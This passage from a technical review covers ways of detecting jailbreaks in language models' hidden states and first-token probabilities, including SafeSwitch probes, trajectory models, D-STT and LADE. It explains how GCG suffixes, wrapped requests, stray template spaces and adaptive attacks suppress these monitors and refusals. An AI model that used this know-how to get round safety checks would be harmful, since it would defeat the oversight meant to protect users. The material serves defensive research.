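The experiment with wider probes is stronger evidence. With 1,024 weighted sums, even a random direction would have an energy of about 25%, yet detection hardly improved, probably because all the probes were trained on the same prompts. A wider probe can respond to more directions, but this training doesn't teach it to use the ones that would reveal a wrapped request. Other probes have had similar trouble. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes for malicious input were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but had learned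 trigger words and typical phrasings, and failed to generalize.

### High scores before the last token

Doda next applied the same probes to every token of the prompt. In 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks across the three models, software found the original request word for word inside the template. In all 279, the probe scored above its threshold somewhere in that request. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the last token of the prompt averaged 0.174. In a sample of plain harmful requests, the score stayed high to the end.

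Doda concludes that the evidence of harm is present earlier in the prompt but no longer detectable at the last token. Maximum pooling can use that earlier evidence because it scores every token and takes the highest score. It flagged 100% of the jailbreaks, but also 100% of the harmless XSTest prompts on all three models.

This result weakens the first one because harmless prompts show the same pattern of a high score followed by a low one. On Llama, the highest score in an XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, the same as for the hidden harmful requests, and the score at the last token averaged 0.229. The probe was trained only on last tokens, so its scores on other tokens may mean little. A high score on the harmful words would be better evidence if harmless passages of similar length scored lower, but Doda doesn't report that comparison.

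Maximum pooling also did worse than the last token on a different detection task in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), with an average AUROC of 0.885 against 0.952. It can work better when the probe is designed for it. The MultiMax probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) use the highest-scoring tokens so that a long harmless text doesn't dilute a short harmful passage. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) defines a less extreme option, which averages the scores in short windows and takes the highest average.

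### Scoring the whole prompt

Doda's alternative is a trajectory model, which judges the sequence of hidden states across the user's message:

1. It compresses each token's hidden state to 64 numbers, using principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the training data vary most.
2. It uses two hidden Markov models, one fitted to plain harmful prompts and one to plain harmless prompts. Each describes a sequence as switching between two modes, with typical values for each mode and probabilities of switching from one token to the next.
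3. It calculates how probable the new sequence is under each of the two and compares the results.

For a sequence z of T tokens, the score is

s = (1/T) × [log p(z | harmful) − log p(z | harmless)]

This is the average, over all tokens, of how much better the harmful model predicts each token from the ones before it. Suppose the five tokens of a wrapped request contribute 2, 2, −0.5, −0.5 and −1. The average is 0.4, so with a threshold of zero the model flags the prompt, even though the last token's contribution is negative. A harmless prompt with one odd token might contribute −1, 2, −1, −1 and −1. Its maximum is also 2, but its average is −0.4, so it passes.

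Doda chose the threshold using only the plain training prompts. "Recovered" in the table means the trajectory model caught a jailbreak that the last-token probe missed.

| Model | Wrapped requests detected | Misses recovered | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 (94.4%) | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 (89.8%) | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 (94.5%) | 6.0% |

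The trajectory model beats the last-token probe on both wrapped requests and XSTest, though Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished defence. The paper lacks an important control, which is to test harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates. XSTest prompts are short, plain questions, so a detector that flagged any long or strange prompt could also do well here. Within each set, Doda found correlations between prompt length and score of −0.03 to 0.48, but this doesn't rule out an effect from the much larger differences in length between the sets. The paper also gives no detection rate for plain harmful requests.

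Results from another detector that follows a trajectory give some support. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026), a linear probe caught only 64.2% of GCG attacks on Llama, and on Mistral the trajectory detector outperformed the probe by up to 75 percentage points.

### Other ways to read a single token

The main convenience of a fixed trigger token is that the software has to read only one hidden state. A trajectory model gives this up, but moving the probe back to the last word of the user's message would keep it. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared this position with the last template token in 15 models, using requests with new wording, persuasive framing or jailbreak wrappers.

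They treat a probe's score as a mixture of two signals, a judgement of the request and the model's plan to refuse. To separate these, they looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. At the last template token, the scores tended to follow each model's own decision. This suggests one reason jailbreaks get past SafeSwitch. A jailbreak template that makes the model less inclined to refuse may also lower the score at that token, even if the model still represents the request as harmful.

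At the last word of the message, the score was largely independent of the refusal decision, but it was less reliable on reworded requests. Latent Guard, an existing detector that reads this position, ranked harmful requests less accurately than a simple word-frequency classifier in every model. The score at the last template token did better. With the threshold set to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, it caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. Some of that gain came from refusals that the researchers' phrase search missed.

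David and Fomin also probe the end of the prompt, but they first add a fixed instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the input. They read the hidden state at the end of that instruction and then delete it, as Any-Depth Alignment does with its inserted header. On types of data absent from training, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma, but by only 0.6 on Qwen, where the probe was already accurate. Asking for a meaningless label, A or B, worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". So preparing the model to classify seems to matter more for ranking than the criterion it is given, although naming the real classes caught more attacks at a low false-positive rate.

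### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

Doda's test was static, so the misses came from attacks that weren't adapted to SafeSwitch. If each new template had an independent 28% chance of getting a request past the Llama probe, an attacker who tried ten templates would have a 96% chance of getting past it at least once. If the misses are instead concentrated in a few templates, an attacker who found one could reuse it. In either case, the attack would succeed only if the model also complied with the request.

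An attacker with white-box access wouldn't need to guess. HakHan's *SafeSwitch* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers the trained probes for download, so anyone with the matching model has that access. Neither Han and colleagues nor Doda reports an attack that uses the probes' scores.

The trajectory model hasn't been tested against adaptive attacks either, and its design creates a different weakness. The attacker writes every token the model scores, and the score is an average, so enough harmless text could dilute a harmful request. In the example above, ten more tokens contributing −0.5 each would lower the wrapped request's score from 0.4 to −0.2. The effect might be less predictable with real text, because each added token also changes the hidden states of the tokens after it. Doda lists adaptive jailbreaks and jailbreaks of controlled length as future work.

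## How jailbreak text changes what the assistant header records

When a jailbreak gets past a probe on the last token of the prompt, the harmful request is still in the prompt, often word for word, but the header's state looks harmless. Several research teams have traced how this happens by blocking or swapping the information that reaches the header. The jailbreaks they studied were designed only to make the model comply, not to evade a probe.

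### Refusals that depend on the header

Each layer's attention step has several attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head computes a vector called a value state from every token so far. It also gives each token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the value states.

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied how much the decision to refuse relies on the assistant header, which they call the template region. They tested six chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama and Mistral families, and paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens so that length couldn't explain any differences.

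The team first measured how much the last token of the prompt attends to each part of the prompt. On Llama-3-8B, the header received an average of 4.5 percentage points more attention for harmful requests than for harmless ones, while the user's message received 5 points less. One head attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request and to the header's word "assistant" in a harmful one. On Llama-2-7B, the header gained only 2.5 points, although the message lost 17.8. Most of the rest of the attention lost by the message went to the first token of the prompt, where heads often put their attention when they have nothing to contribute.

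A model may attend to a token without using much of the information there, so the team also tried activation patching, which replaces parts of one computation with parts of another. They recomputed the last token of a harmful prompt, but replaced the value states of either the message or the header with those from the paired harmless prompt. A linear probe on the final layer measured how far this moved the model towards complying. Replacing the header's value states in a few important heads moved the model much closer to complying, while replacing the message's had little effect in most models.

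The model had already computed the header's value states from the user's words, so those states still carried evidence of harm when the team replaced the message. The experiment shows that the last token gets most of this evidence indirectly, through the header tokens before it. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with a search for the smallest changes to hidden states that make a jailbroken model refuse. In early layers, refusal depended mostly on the user's tokens, and in middle layers the useful changes shifted towards the header.

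Leong and colleagues then kept the harmless value states in the header while the model wrote its reply. Although the user's message stayed the same, the models complied about as often as they did under three established jailbreaks. Patching worked notably better than the jailbreaks on the two Llama-3 models, which were the most resistant to them. Patching requires control over the model's internals, so it isn't a practical attack. It can also transfer more than the signal that a prompt is harmless. One patched answer to a harmful request opened by announcing a simple maths problem, apparently left over from the other prompt.

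The team tested jailbreaks from AIM (a human-written role-play prompt), PAIR, and AmpleGCG (a language model trained to produce suffixes like those of GCG). They built a probe for every layer and header position of Llama-3-8B and counted how often each one classified the state as harmful. For failed jailbreaks, the count near the end of the header started low but rose sharply in the middle layers, to about the level of plain harmful requests, while for successful ones it rose only modestly. Successful jailbreaks lowered the count at every header position, so reading a different header token would probably not have fixed the check.

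### Applying the header's probe to the answer

To make safety less dependent on the header, Leong and colleagues applied a header probe to the answer as well. Probes from the middle layers still separated harmful from harmless answers fairly accurately over the first 50 tokens. When the probe detects harm at a token, the software changes that token's hidden state h:

h ← h + αd, if h·d > λ

Here d is the probe's direction, from harmless towards harmful, λ is the threshold and α sets the strength of the change. Adding d makes the state look more harmful, which makes the model more likely to refuse. Any-Depth Alignment also checks the answer, but it reinserts the header instead of reading the answer's own tokens.

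| Model | Attack | Success without the change | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The team chose the layer, header position and threshold using answers from successful PAIR and AmpleGCG attacks, which may make the method look more effective against those two, although the test requests were different. The team didn't use AIM to choose these settings, and its success rate on Gemma-2 still fell to zero. The paper gives no figures for how often the method disrupts harmless answers. Leong and colleagues describe the method as a proof of concept, since the model itself still relies on the header.

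### Suffixes that crowd out the request

GCG adds a string of characters, called a suffix, to the end of a request. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) generated 1,200 such suffixes for Gemma-2 2B, each designed for a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The team calls this share a suffix's universality.

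They then took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and, in every layer, prevented the header from attending to the suffix. Nearly all the jailbreaks failed. Preventing later tokens in the reply from doing so only occasionally made a jailbreak fail. For the reverse test, they used 300 pairs of a failed and a successful attack on the same request. They copied the output of the header's attention steps from the successful attack to the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

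To find out how a suffix affects the header, the team measured its "dominance". At each layer, the attention step adds a vector y to the hidden state of the header's last token. This vector is the sum of contributions from all the tokens so far. For a group of tokens G that together contribute y_G,

dominance(G) = (y_G · y) / ‖y‖²

The dominance scores of all the groups add up to 1. Suppose a request contributes (1, 0), a suffix contributes (1, 2), and other tokens contribute nothing. The total is (2, 2), whose squared length is 8. The request's dominance score is (1 × 2 + 0 × 2) / 8 = 0.25, and the suffix's is (1 × 2 + 2 × 2) / 8 = 0.75.

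GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text across 30 harmful requests, averaged over the upper half of the layers. The other text included random words, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak. The request's dominance also shrank. In one example, it began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix became dominant after layer 15.

More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant. Among 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance at layer 20 was 0.55, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The pattern persisted when the team measured dominance only in attempts that the model refused, so successful attempts alone don't explain it.

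This is a plausible reason why a header probe might miss the request, though Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test such a probe. But dominance measures how large a contribution is in the direction of the total. A linear probe can put a heavy weight on a small contribution, so it could still detect a request with low dominance.

The team's mitigation limits the strongest contributions while the model runs:

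1. The software considers every contribution from the user's tokens to the header tokens, in all heads and layers.
2. It selects the 1% with the highest attention weights.
3. It scales these down to a tenth of their size.

The software works without identifying which tokens belong to a suffix, so it treats every prompt the same way. The team tested this on 1,500 GCG prompts, about 60% of which originally succeeded. They measured any loss in normal performance with AlpacaEval, which rates answers to everyday instructions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

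| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The mitigation has only a small downside, but nearly a quarter of the attacks still succeed on the largest of the three models. It may also do little against hand-written jailbreaks, which rely much less on dominance. The test used suffixes made for the unprotected models, not ones adapted to the mitigation.

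### Harm at the last word, refusal in the header

Leong and colleagues treat the header as the place where evidence of harm collects. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that the header mainly reflects whether the model will refuse, and that the model's judgement of harm is clearest one step earlier, at the last token of the user's message. They became interested in this difference after finding that models refused harmful requests much less often when the header was removed from prompts.

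They compared the two positions using plain requests that the model had handled wrongly, either by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. At the last token of the message, the harmful requests that it answered had hidden states close to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the header, their states were closer to those of harmless requests that it had answered. The harmless requests that it refused showed the opposite pattern. The team also tried neighbouring positions, and only the last token of the message tracked harm in every model.

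Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation, which is that the header might also hold a judgement of harm and the model might have misjudged the requests it handled wrongly. To investigate, they computed a refusal direction from the header and a harmfulness direction from the last token of the message. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average states of harmful and harmless requests at that token. On Llama-2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so they were almost at right angles. Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests could make the model refuse.

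The team then added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In one example with a harmful request, the model correctly answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

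The refusal direction therefore seems to push the model towards negative wording, whatever the question. On the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer, and one of the authors replied that the direction works shallowly, by producing words that express refusal. This supports the claim that refusal and harm are separate. But the push towards "No" could hide a change in the model's judgement, so the test doesn't prove that the refusal direction doesn't affect that judgement.

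Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal in the header was weak overall for jailbreak prompts, while the harm signal at the end of the message stayed strong for some kinds of jailbreak. They built a detector, Latent Guard, that uses the harm signal. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken the Qwen2 model, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3.

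Later tests have been less favourable to reading at the end of the message, although a separate harm signal would make it look like the better place. In Mishra and colleagues' comparison, Latent Guard caught only 24% of harmful prompts with new wording, fewer than the models themselves refused at the same false-alarm rate. The last word is also a less stable place to read because the attacker chooses it, as in a GCG attack, where the message ends in the suffix. In a small test on Gemma-2 2B, Leong and colleagues found that a quotation mark at the end of a jailbreak carried part of the refusal signal, as if it extended the header.

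On plain requests, the choice of position hardly affects detection. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, computed one harm direction from the last header token and another from the largest values across all the prompt's tokens. In four small chat models, the two directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each worked at the other's position, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99. This is less surprising given that models refuse most plain harmful requests and answer most plain harmless ones. A probe trained on such data can learn to predict refusal and still seem to detect harm, until a jailbreak gets the model to answer a harmful request.

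Llorente-Saguer also tested models that other developers had modified to remove the refusal direction. A harm direction across the whole prompt detected harmful prompts about as well in these models as in the originals, with AUROCs within 0.003. So a harm signal can remain after the refusal direction is removed, at least on plain prompts. The choice of layer may also matter, since *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B differ most in the late layers.

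### One character after the header

The model's reply can also change while the header's state stays the same. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) discovered this when they accidentally added a space after the complete chat template, where the model starts its reply, during another experiment. They report the effect in their AAAI paper, *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*. The table shows how often models failed to refuse 100 harmful requests from AdvBench.

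| Model | Nothing added | One space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22% | 79% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

The team counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as harmful. When they checked 80 answers by hand, this rule was right for 74.

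The researchers' explanation is that tokenizers usually merge a space with the word after it, so a lone space is rare in training data and tends to come before a number. After the added space, several models began their replies with a number, which often led to a list instead of a refusal. Llama-2 normally starts its replies with a space, which may be why it was unaffected. To test the explanation, the researchers fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on 1,000 ordinary examples whose answers began with a space. With an added space, this model failed 23% of the time, compared with 99% after the same training without the spaces. Adding other punctuation still made the model trained with spaces fail.

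An ordinary user, or someone who writes a web page that the model reads, could not place the character there, because the software adds the header after their text. Only someone who can edit the template, or a customer who is allowed to prefill the reply, could do so. Lin and colleagues used prefills to test two hosted models. The most effective single character raised the failure rate from 0% to 33% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 19% to 58% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lin and colleagues describe the method as a way to study models, not as a practical attack. But an operator could cause the same problem by accidentally leaving a stray space in a template file.

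As with any prefill, a probe on a particular header token gives the same score as before, even though the model is now much more likely to comply. The probe's protection against the added text depends on how the operator's software finds that token. If the software takes the last token of the prompt, it would read the added character instead, and the score there can't be assumed reliable because the probe wasn't trained on that position.

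### Attention heads that still respond

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, present evidence that a successful jailbreak still leaves something in the header for a probe to find, although Leong's and Ben-Tov's results could suggest otherwise. They started with about 10,000 jailbreak attempts and kept the cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak, which left 176 pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B.

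Researchers measured how much each attention head's output at the end of the instruction contributes to the refusal direction in the middle layers. Among the heads that distinguish harmful from harmless requests, about 20 in each model contributed less under attack, and more than 60% of these were in the first four layers. Another 17 heads in Llama-3 and 19 in Llama-2, mostly in layers 5 to 12, contributed more. The contributions of 80 other heads in Llama-3 and 43 in Llama-2 changed relatively little.

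The heads that jailbreaks weaken have a large effect on refusal. Artificially weakening just eight of them made Llama-3, which had almost never complied with plain harmful requests, comply with 95%, and Llama-2 with 82%. When about 20 random heads were weakened instead, Llama-3 complied with 4% and Llama-2 with 10%.

The heads that became stronger help maintain activity in the middle layers. Suppressing them during attacks lowered the average activity there by 14% in Llama-3 and 18% in Llama-2, so other components must also sustain it. Even without this suppression, the jailbreaks lowered that activity by 28% in Llama-3 and 44% in Llama-2, compared with plain harmful requests.

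It is also less clear that these heads detect harm. Yin and colleagues separated the effect of the request's words on each head from the effect of the jailbreak text around them. The request's words had little effect on either group of heads, while the jailbreak text weakened one group and strengthened the other by about 1.5 standard deviations each. The strengthened heads may respond to text that looks like a jailbreak, whether or not the request inside is harmful. That would still be useful for detection, but could cause false alarms on harmless requests with elaborate role play or formatting.

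The team built a detector that combines many internal signals, including some from outside these two groups. They scored it with macro-F1, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On Llama-3-8B, it averaged 0.888 over ten public collections, slightly above the guard model WildGuard at 0.880. It also scored 0.943 on WildJailbreak, which includes harmless prompts that resemble attacks, so that score is some evidence that false alarms are limited. On Llama-2-7B the average was only 0.752, and on HarmBench's adversarial prompts the detector scored 0.797, below the 0.832 for the model's own refusals.

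A check could therefore work better if it read several layers or heads instead of one hidden state. It could still read them at the same fixed position, since the surviving signals are present at the end of the prompt. But the attacks in these collections don't target the detector, so the results don't show whether those signals would survive an attacker who tried to suppress them too.

### Suppression as a side effect

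An attacker can suppress a check that relies on the trigger token without knowing which token it is or what the probe's weights are. GCG, PAIR and AIM all try to change the model's reply. The model uses the header to prepare that reply, so text that makes it comply will usually change the header's state too. If the probe relies on the same features as the model's refusal, its score then falls.

Jailbreak text that gets an answer often doesn't lower the probe's score enough to avoid detection. SafeSwitch's probe still caught most wrapped requests, and Dong and colleagues' probes still detected rewritten instructions that the agent obeyed. An attacker with knowledge of the probe can search for text that both gets an answer and lowers the score.

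An overall detection rate can make a check look much more useful than it is, because it includes jailbreaks that the model would have refused anyway. Operators should also measure detection on the harmful requests that the model answers. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, a detector at the last header token caught 44% of harmful prompts overall, but detectors at that position caught only 15% to 20% of the ones the model answered. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that doesn't use the header's state, caught 19% of the answered prompts.

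## Checks that force or read the first token of the reply

The last hidden state of the assistant header determines the probabilities for the first token of the reply. If a jailbreak has changed that state, the reply may open with "Sure" instead of the start of a refusal, and the rest of the reply usually complies too. One kind of check forces every reply to begin the way the model's refusals do. Another classifies the request using those first-token probabilities, without forcing how the reply begins.

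### Forcing the first word of a refusal

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, proposed a method of the first kind, called D-STT. It relies on the fact that a model's refusals nearly all begin alike:

1. The team gave a model 36 harmful requests and collected two refusals to each, using GPT-4 to confirm that they were real refusals.
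2. They counted the first tokens. Of Llama-2-7B's 72 refusals, 63 began with "I", 6 with "As" and 3 with "It".
3. For every new prompt, harmful or not, the software draws the first token of the reply at random with those frequencies. The model then writes the rest as usual.

All the refusals from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B began with "I", and so did those from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The forced first token, "I", can begin almost any reply. When a user asked how to wrap a present, Llama-2 continued it with "'m glad you asked". After a harmful request, safety training makes "cannot" or "apologize" a likely continuation, so the model can still refuse even if the jailbreak would have made it start with "Sure". D-STT has no separate step for classifying the request, which the model in effect does when it chooses its second token.

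Gu and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks with 50 prompts each. The table shows success rates for three of them, without and with D-STT. DeepInception hides the request in nested stories, and ReNeLLM hides it in a task such as completing a story or code.

| Model | AutoDAN | DeepInception | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 88% → 0% | 100% → 6% | 100% → 46% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2% → 0% | 10% → 8% | 0% → 0% |
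| Qwen2.5-7B | 18% → 0% | 84% → 38% | 96% → 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66% → 20% | 86% → 18% | 78% → 40% |

Over all eight attacks, the average share of replies counted as harmful fell from 78.5% to 8% on Vicuna and from 51% to 15% on Qwen2.5. The team counted a reply as harmful unless it contained a standard refusal phrase, which could make a method that forces the first word of many such phrases look more effective than it is. But two people read 50 of the replies counted as harmless for each model and found no harmful ones.

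D-STT has little effect on ordinary conversation. GPT-4's average rating of Llama-2's answers fell from 4.11 to 4.05 out of 5, and replies took 2% longer. The effect is larger on other tests. Gemma-2 refused 20.8% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 12.0%. On HumanEval, a programming test, Qwen2.5's score fell from 72.0% to 63.4% and Gemma-2's from 58.5% to 51.8%, even though software stripped the forced opening from the code. A company selling a coding assistant would probably disagree with Gu and colleagues, who call these losses extremely marginal.

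### One, two or four tokens

The team also forced Llama-2 to start its reply with the first two or four tokens of a refusal. They measured usability by comparing the average GPT-4 rating with the undefended model's.

| Tokens forced | Loss of usability | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | Baseline for comparison |
| 2 | 11.1% | The same |
| 4 | 23.5% | 3.1% better |

Forcing only the first token of the reply gave nearly all of the safety benefit on Llama-2, and the model could still answer or refuse. Forcing a second token such as "cannot" commits the model to refusing, whatever the user asked.

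The choice of token also matters. Under the PAIR attack, forcing "Hi" lowered the success rate on Vicuna from 88% to 46%, while D-STT lowered it to 6%. On Llama-2, "Hi" left the rate at 18%, while D-STT lowered it to zero. So some of the benefit on Vicuna may come from preventing the opening the attack was aiming for, but the rest depends on using a token the model associates with refusing.

### Getting past a forced "I"

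An attacker who controls only the user message can't remove the forced token and would gain nothing by forging it. The attacker instead needs a harmful reply that begins with "I".

Gu and colleagues tried two attacks of this sort against D-STT. In the first, they told the model to avoid the words that usually come second in its refusals. This never succeeded on Vicuna or Llama-2. The second was a version of GCG that was given the forced token and searched for a suffix that would make a friendly phrase follow it. Its success rate was zero on all four models. In one case, Llama-2 produced the friendly phrase but then refused anyway.

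The second result is weaker than it looks. It covers only 20 requests, and an attack that worked 10% of the time would fail on all 20 about one time in eight. The team also computed the suffixes on Llama-2, the most resistant of the four models, and reused them on the others, so only the Llama-2 result comes from an attacker with access to the target model's weights.

A static attack shows a more practical weakness. When a ReNeLLM prompt asked Vicuna to complete some code, the model continued the forced "I" by saying it had improved the code, then wrote the harmful steps. This is suppression, because the genuine trigger token is in place but no longer leads to a refusal. A task with a rigid output format seems to let the model follow "I" with an innocuous statement instead of a refusal.

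A prefill would put the attacker's text at the start of the reply, where D-STT places its token. The software could insert "I" after the prefill, but the word wouldn't have the same association with refusal in the middle of a compliant answer.

### A trained refusal token

Other methods read the first position without forcing anything. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, added two new tokens to the vocabulary of Llama-3 8B, one meaning "refuse" and the other "respond". They fine-tuned the model on answers that each began with the appropriate one. When a new request x arrives, the software checks

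P(refuse | x) > T

where T is a threshold chosen by the operator. If the probability is above T, the software puts the refuse token at the start of the reply, and the model normally continues with a refusal. The operator can therefore change how often the model refuses without retraining it. A version with five refuse tokens allows separate control over categories such as unsafe requests and questions that lack necessary information.

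Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Request | P(refuse) | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.62 | Refuse | Refuse |
| The same request in a jailbreak | 0.22 | Answer | Refuse |
| Harmless question that sounds alarming | 0.30 | Answer | Refuse |
| Cake recipe | 0.01 | Answer | Answer |

With T lowered to 0.2, the check catches the jailbreak but also refuses the alarming question. No threshold can separate the two, because the harmless question has the higher probability. Jain and colleagues reduced this kind of overlap by adding about 1,000 training examples of answerable requests that resemble ones the model should refuse. Their main test, which contains 1,000 requests to refuse and 379 to answer, measures calibration, not resistance to jailbreaks.

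There is little reason to expect this check to resist jailbreaks well. A model computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the values in the header's final hidden state. If "refuse" and "respond" share nearly all the probability, comparing P(refuse) with T is equivalent to applying a linear probe to that state, with weights equal to the difference between the two tokens' weights. Text that makes the model more likely to answer should therefore lower P(refuse), just as it lowers the scores of other header probes.

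The respond token also allows a kind of spoofing that D-STT doesn't. The model has learned to answer after this token, so a customer who could place it at the start of the reply might bypass the threshold. The operator's software therefore has to keep both tokens out of customers' text and measure the probability at the end of the header, before any prefill.

### Reading the whole distribution

A model that has no special refuse token still gives some probability to words such as "Sorry". Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, found that a classifier using only such words works well on some models and badly on others. It wrongly flagged 7% of harmless requests on Qwen3-8B, but 39% on Mistral-7B and 46% on Qwen2-7B. Their own method, LADE (October 2026), uses many more tokens:

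1. It averages the first-token probabilities of Llama-3-8B over 253 harmful requests and over the harmless questions in XSTest, then selects the 500 tokens whose averages differ most.
2. It finds the nearest equivalents of those tokens in the vocabulary of the model it is protecting.
3. For each new request, it takes the model's probabilities for the 500 tokens and rescales them to add up to 1.
4. It measures the average distance from this list of numbers to the five closest lists from known harmful requests. If the distance is below a threshold, the software blocks the request before the model writes anything.

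Using a single token gave an accuracy of 45%, ten gave 89% and 500 gave 97%. Accuracy fell to 92% when the check read the second token of the reply instead of the first, and to 84% when it read the third. On Llama-3, a check took 34 milliseconds, compared with 553 for the guard model WildGuard, and its average accuracy was slightly higher (96.9% compared with 94.7%).

The next table adds up the harmful replies that Lee and colleagues report for 304 jailbreak prompts from five attacks.

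| Model | No defence | LADE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34 | 11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2-7B | 103 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88 | 29 |
| Gemma-7B | 237 | 79 |
| Mistral-7B | 183 | 11 |

The LADE column may overstate the number of harmful replies. For PAIR on Llama-3, the count rises from 5 without a defence to 11 with LADE, which is odd for a filter that can only block requests. LADE failed to flag the same number of those 50 prompts, 11, so the team may have counted every unflagged jailbreak as a harmful reply.

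LADE barely protected Gemma-7B against AutoDAN, which succeeded with 42 of 50 prompts without LADE and 41 with it. LADE blocks only requests that resemble known harmful ones, so a jailbreak that produces an unusual distribution passes by default. False alarms also vary a lot between models. LADE blocked 82 of 500 everyday instructions on Mistral, but would have blocked only one of them on Llama-3.

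In an earlier experiment, *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) used a similar nearest-neighbour classifier to predict refusals, thank-you replies and greetings from the first token, in order to save computation. Some innocent requests ended up close to the refusals, including an instruction to translate a sentence that the user had forgotten to include and a request for a cake recipe that the system prompt had banned. The first-token distribution therefore shows that the model is about to decline, which it may do for reasons other than harm.

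### LADE's tests against a prefill and an informed attacker

Lee and colleagues report accuracy above 99% on all six models against what they call prefilling-based attacks. In that test, however, the user's message instructs the model to begin its reply affirmatively, and the attacker never controls the reply itself. The test also contains only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged every message with that instruction would have done equally well.

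A true prefill would not change the distribution at the end of the header. But if the software reads the distribution for the first token that the model itself chooses, that position comes after the attacker's words, and LADE has no reference data for it.

In their other, more demanding adaptive test, Lee and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of LADE and extended GCG so that the search also tried to move the request away from LADE's harmful examples. LADE's detection rate on 50 harmful prompts fell from 100% to 48%. Equivalent attacks on guard models lowered WildGuard's detection rate to 22% and Llama Guard 3's to 2%. Lee and colleagues suggest that LADE held up better because the attacker has to change the first-token distribution of the same model that must then write the harmful answer. These figures measure only detection, so the share of attacks that both evaded LADE and got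 a harmful answer may be lower than 52%.

Adding attacks that LADE had missed to a second set of examples raised its detection of new AutoDAN prompts from 42% to 93.5%, but also raised false alarms from 2.2% to 5.4%. When the team repeated the adaptive attack against this extended version, detection fell again, to 48%, compared with 24% for the original version in the same test.

Using only the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens, LADE made the same decision as with the full distribution for 6,998 of 6,999 requests. This is convenient for an operator who rents a model from another company. But some services also give customers these probabilities, and an attacker who received them and knew LADE's tokens and examples could calculate the score of any prompt without the model's weights.

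### Reasoning models that begin with "Okay"

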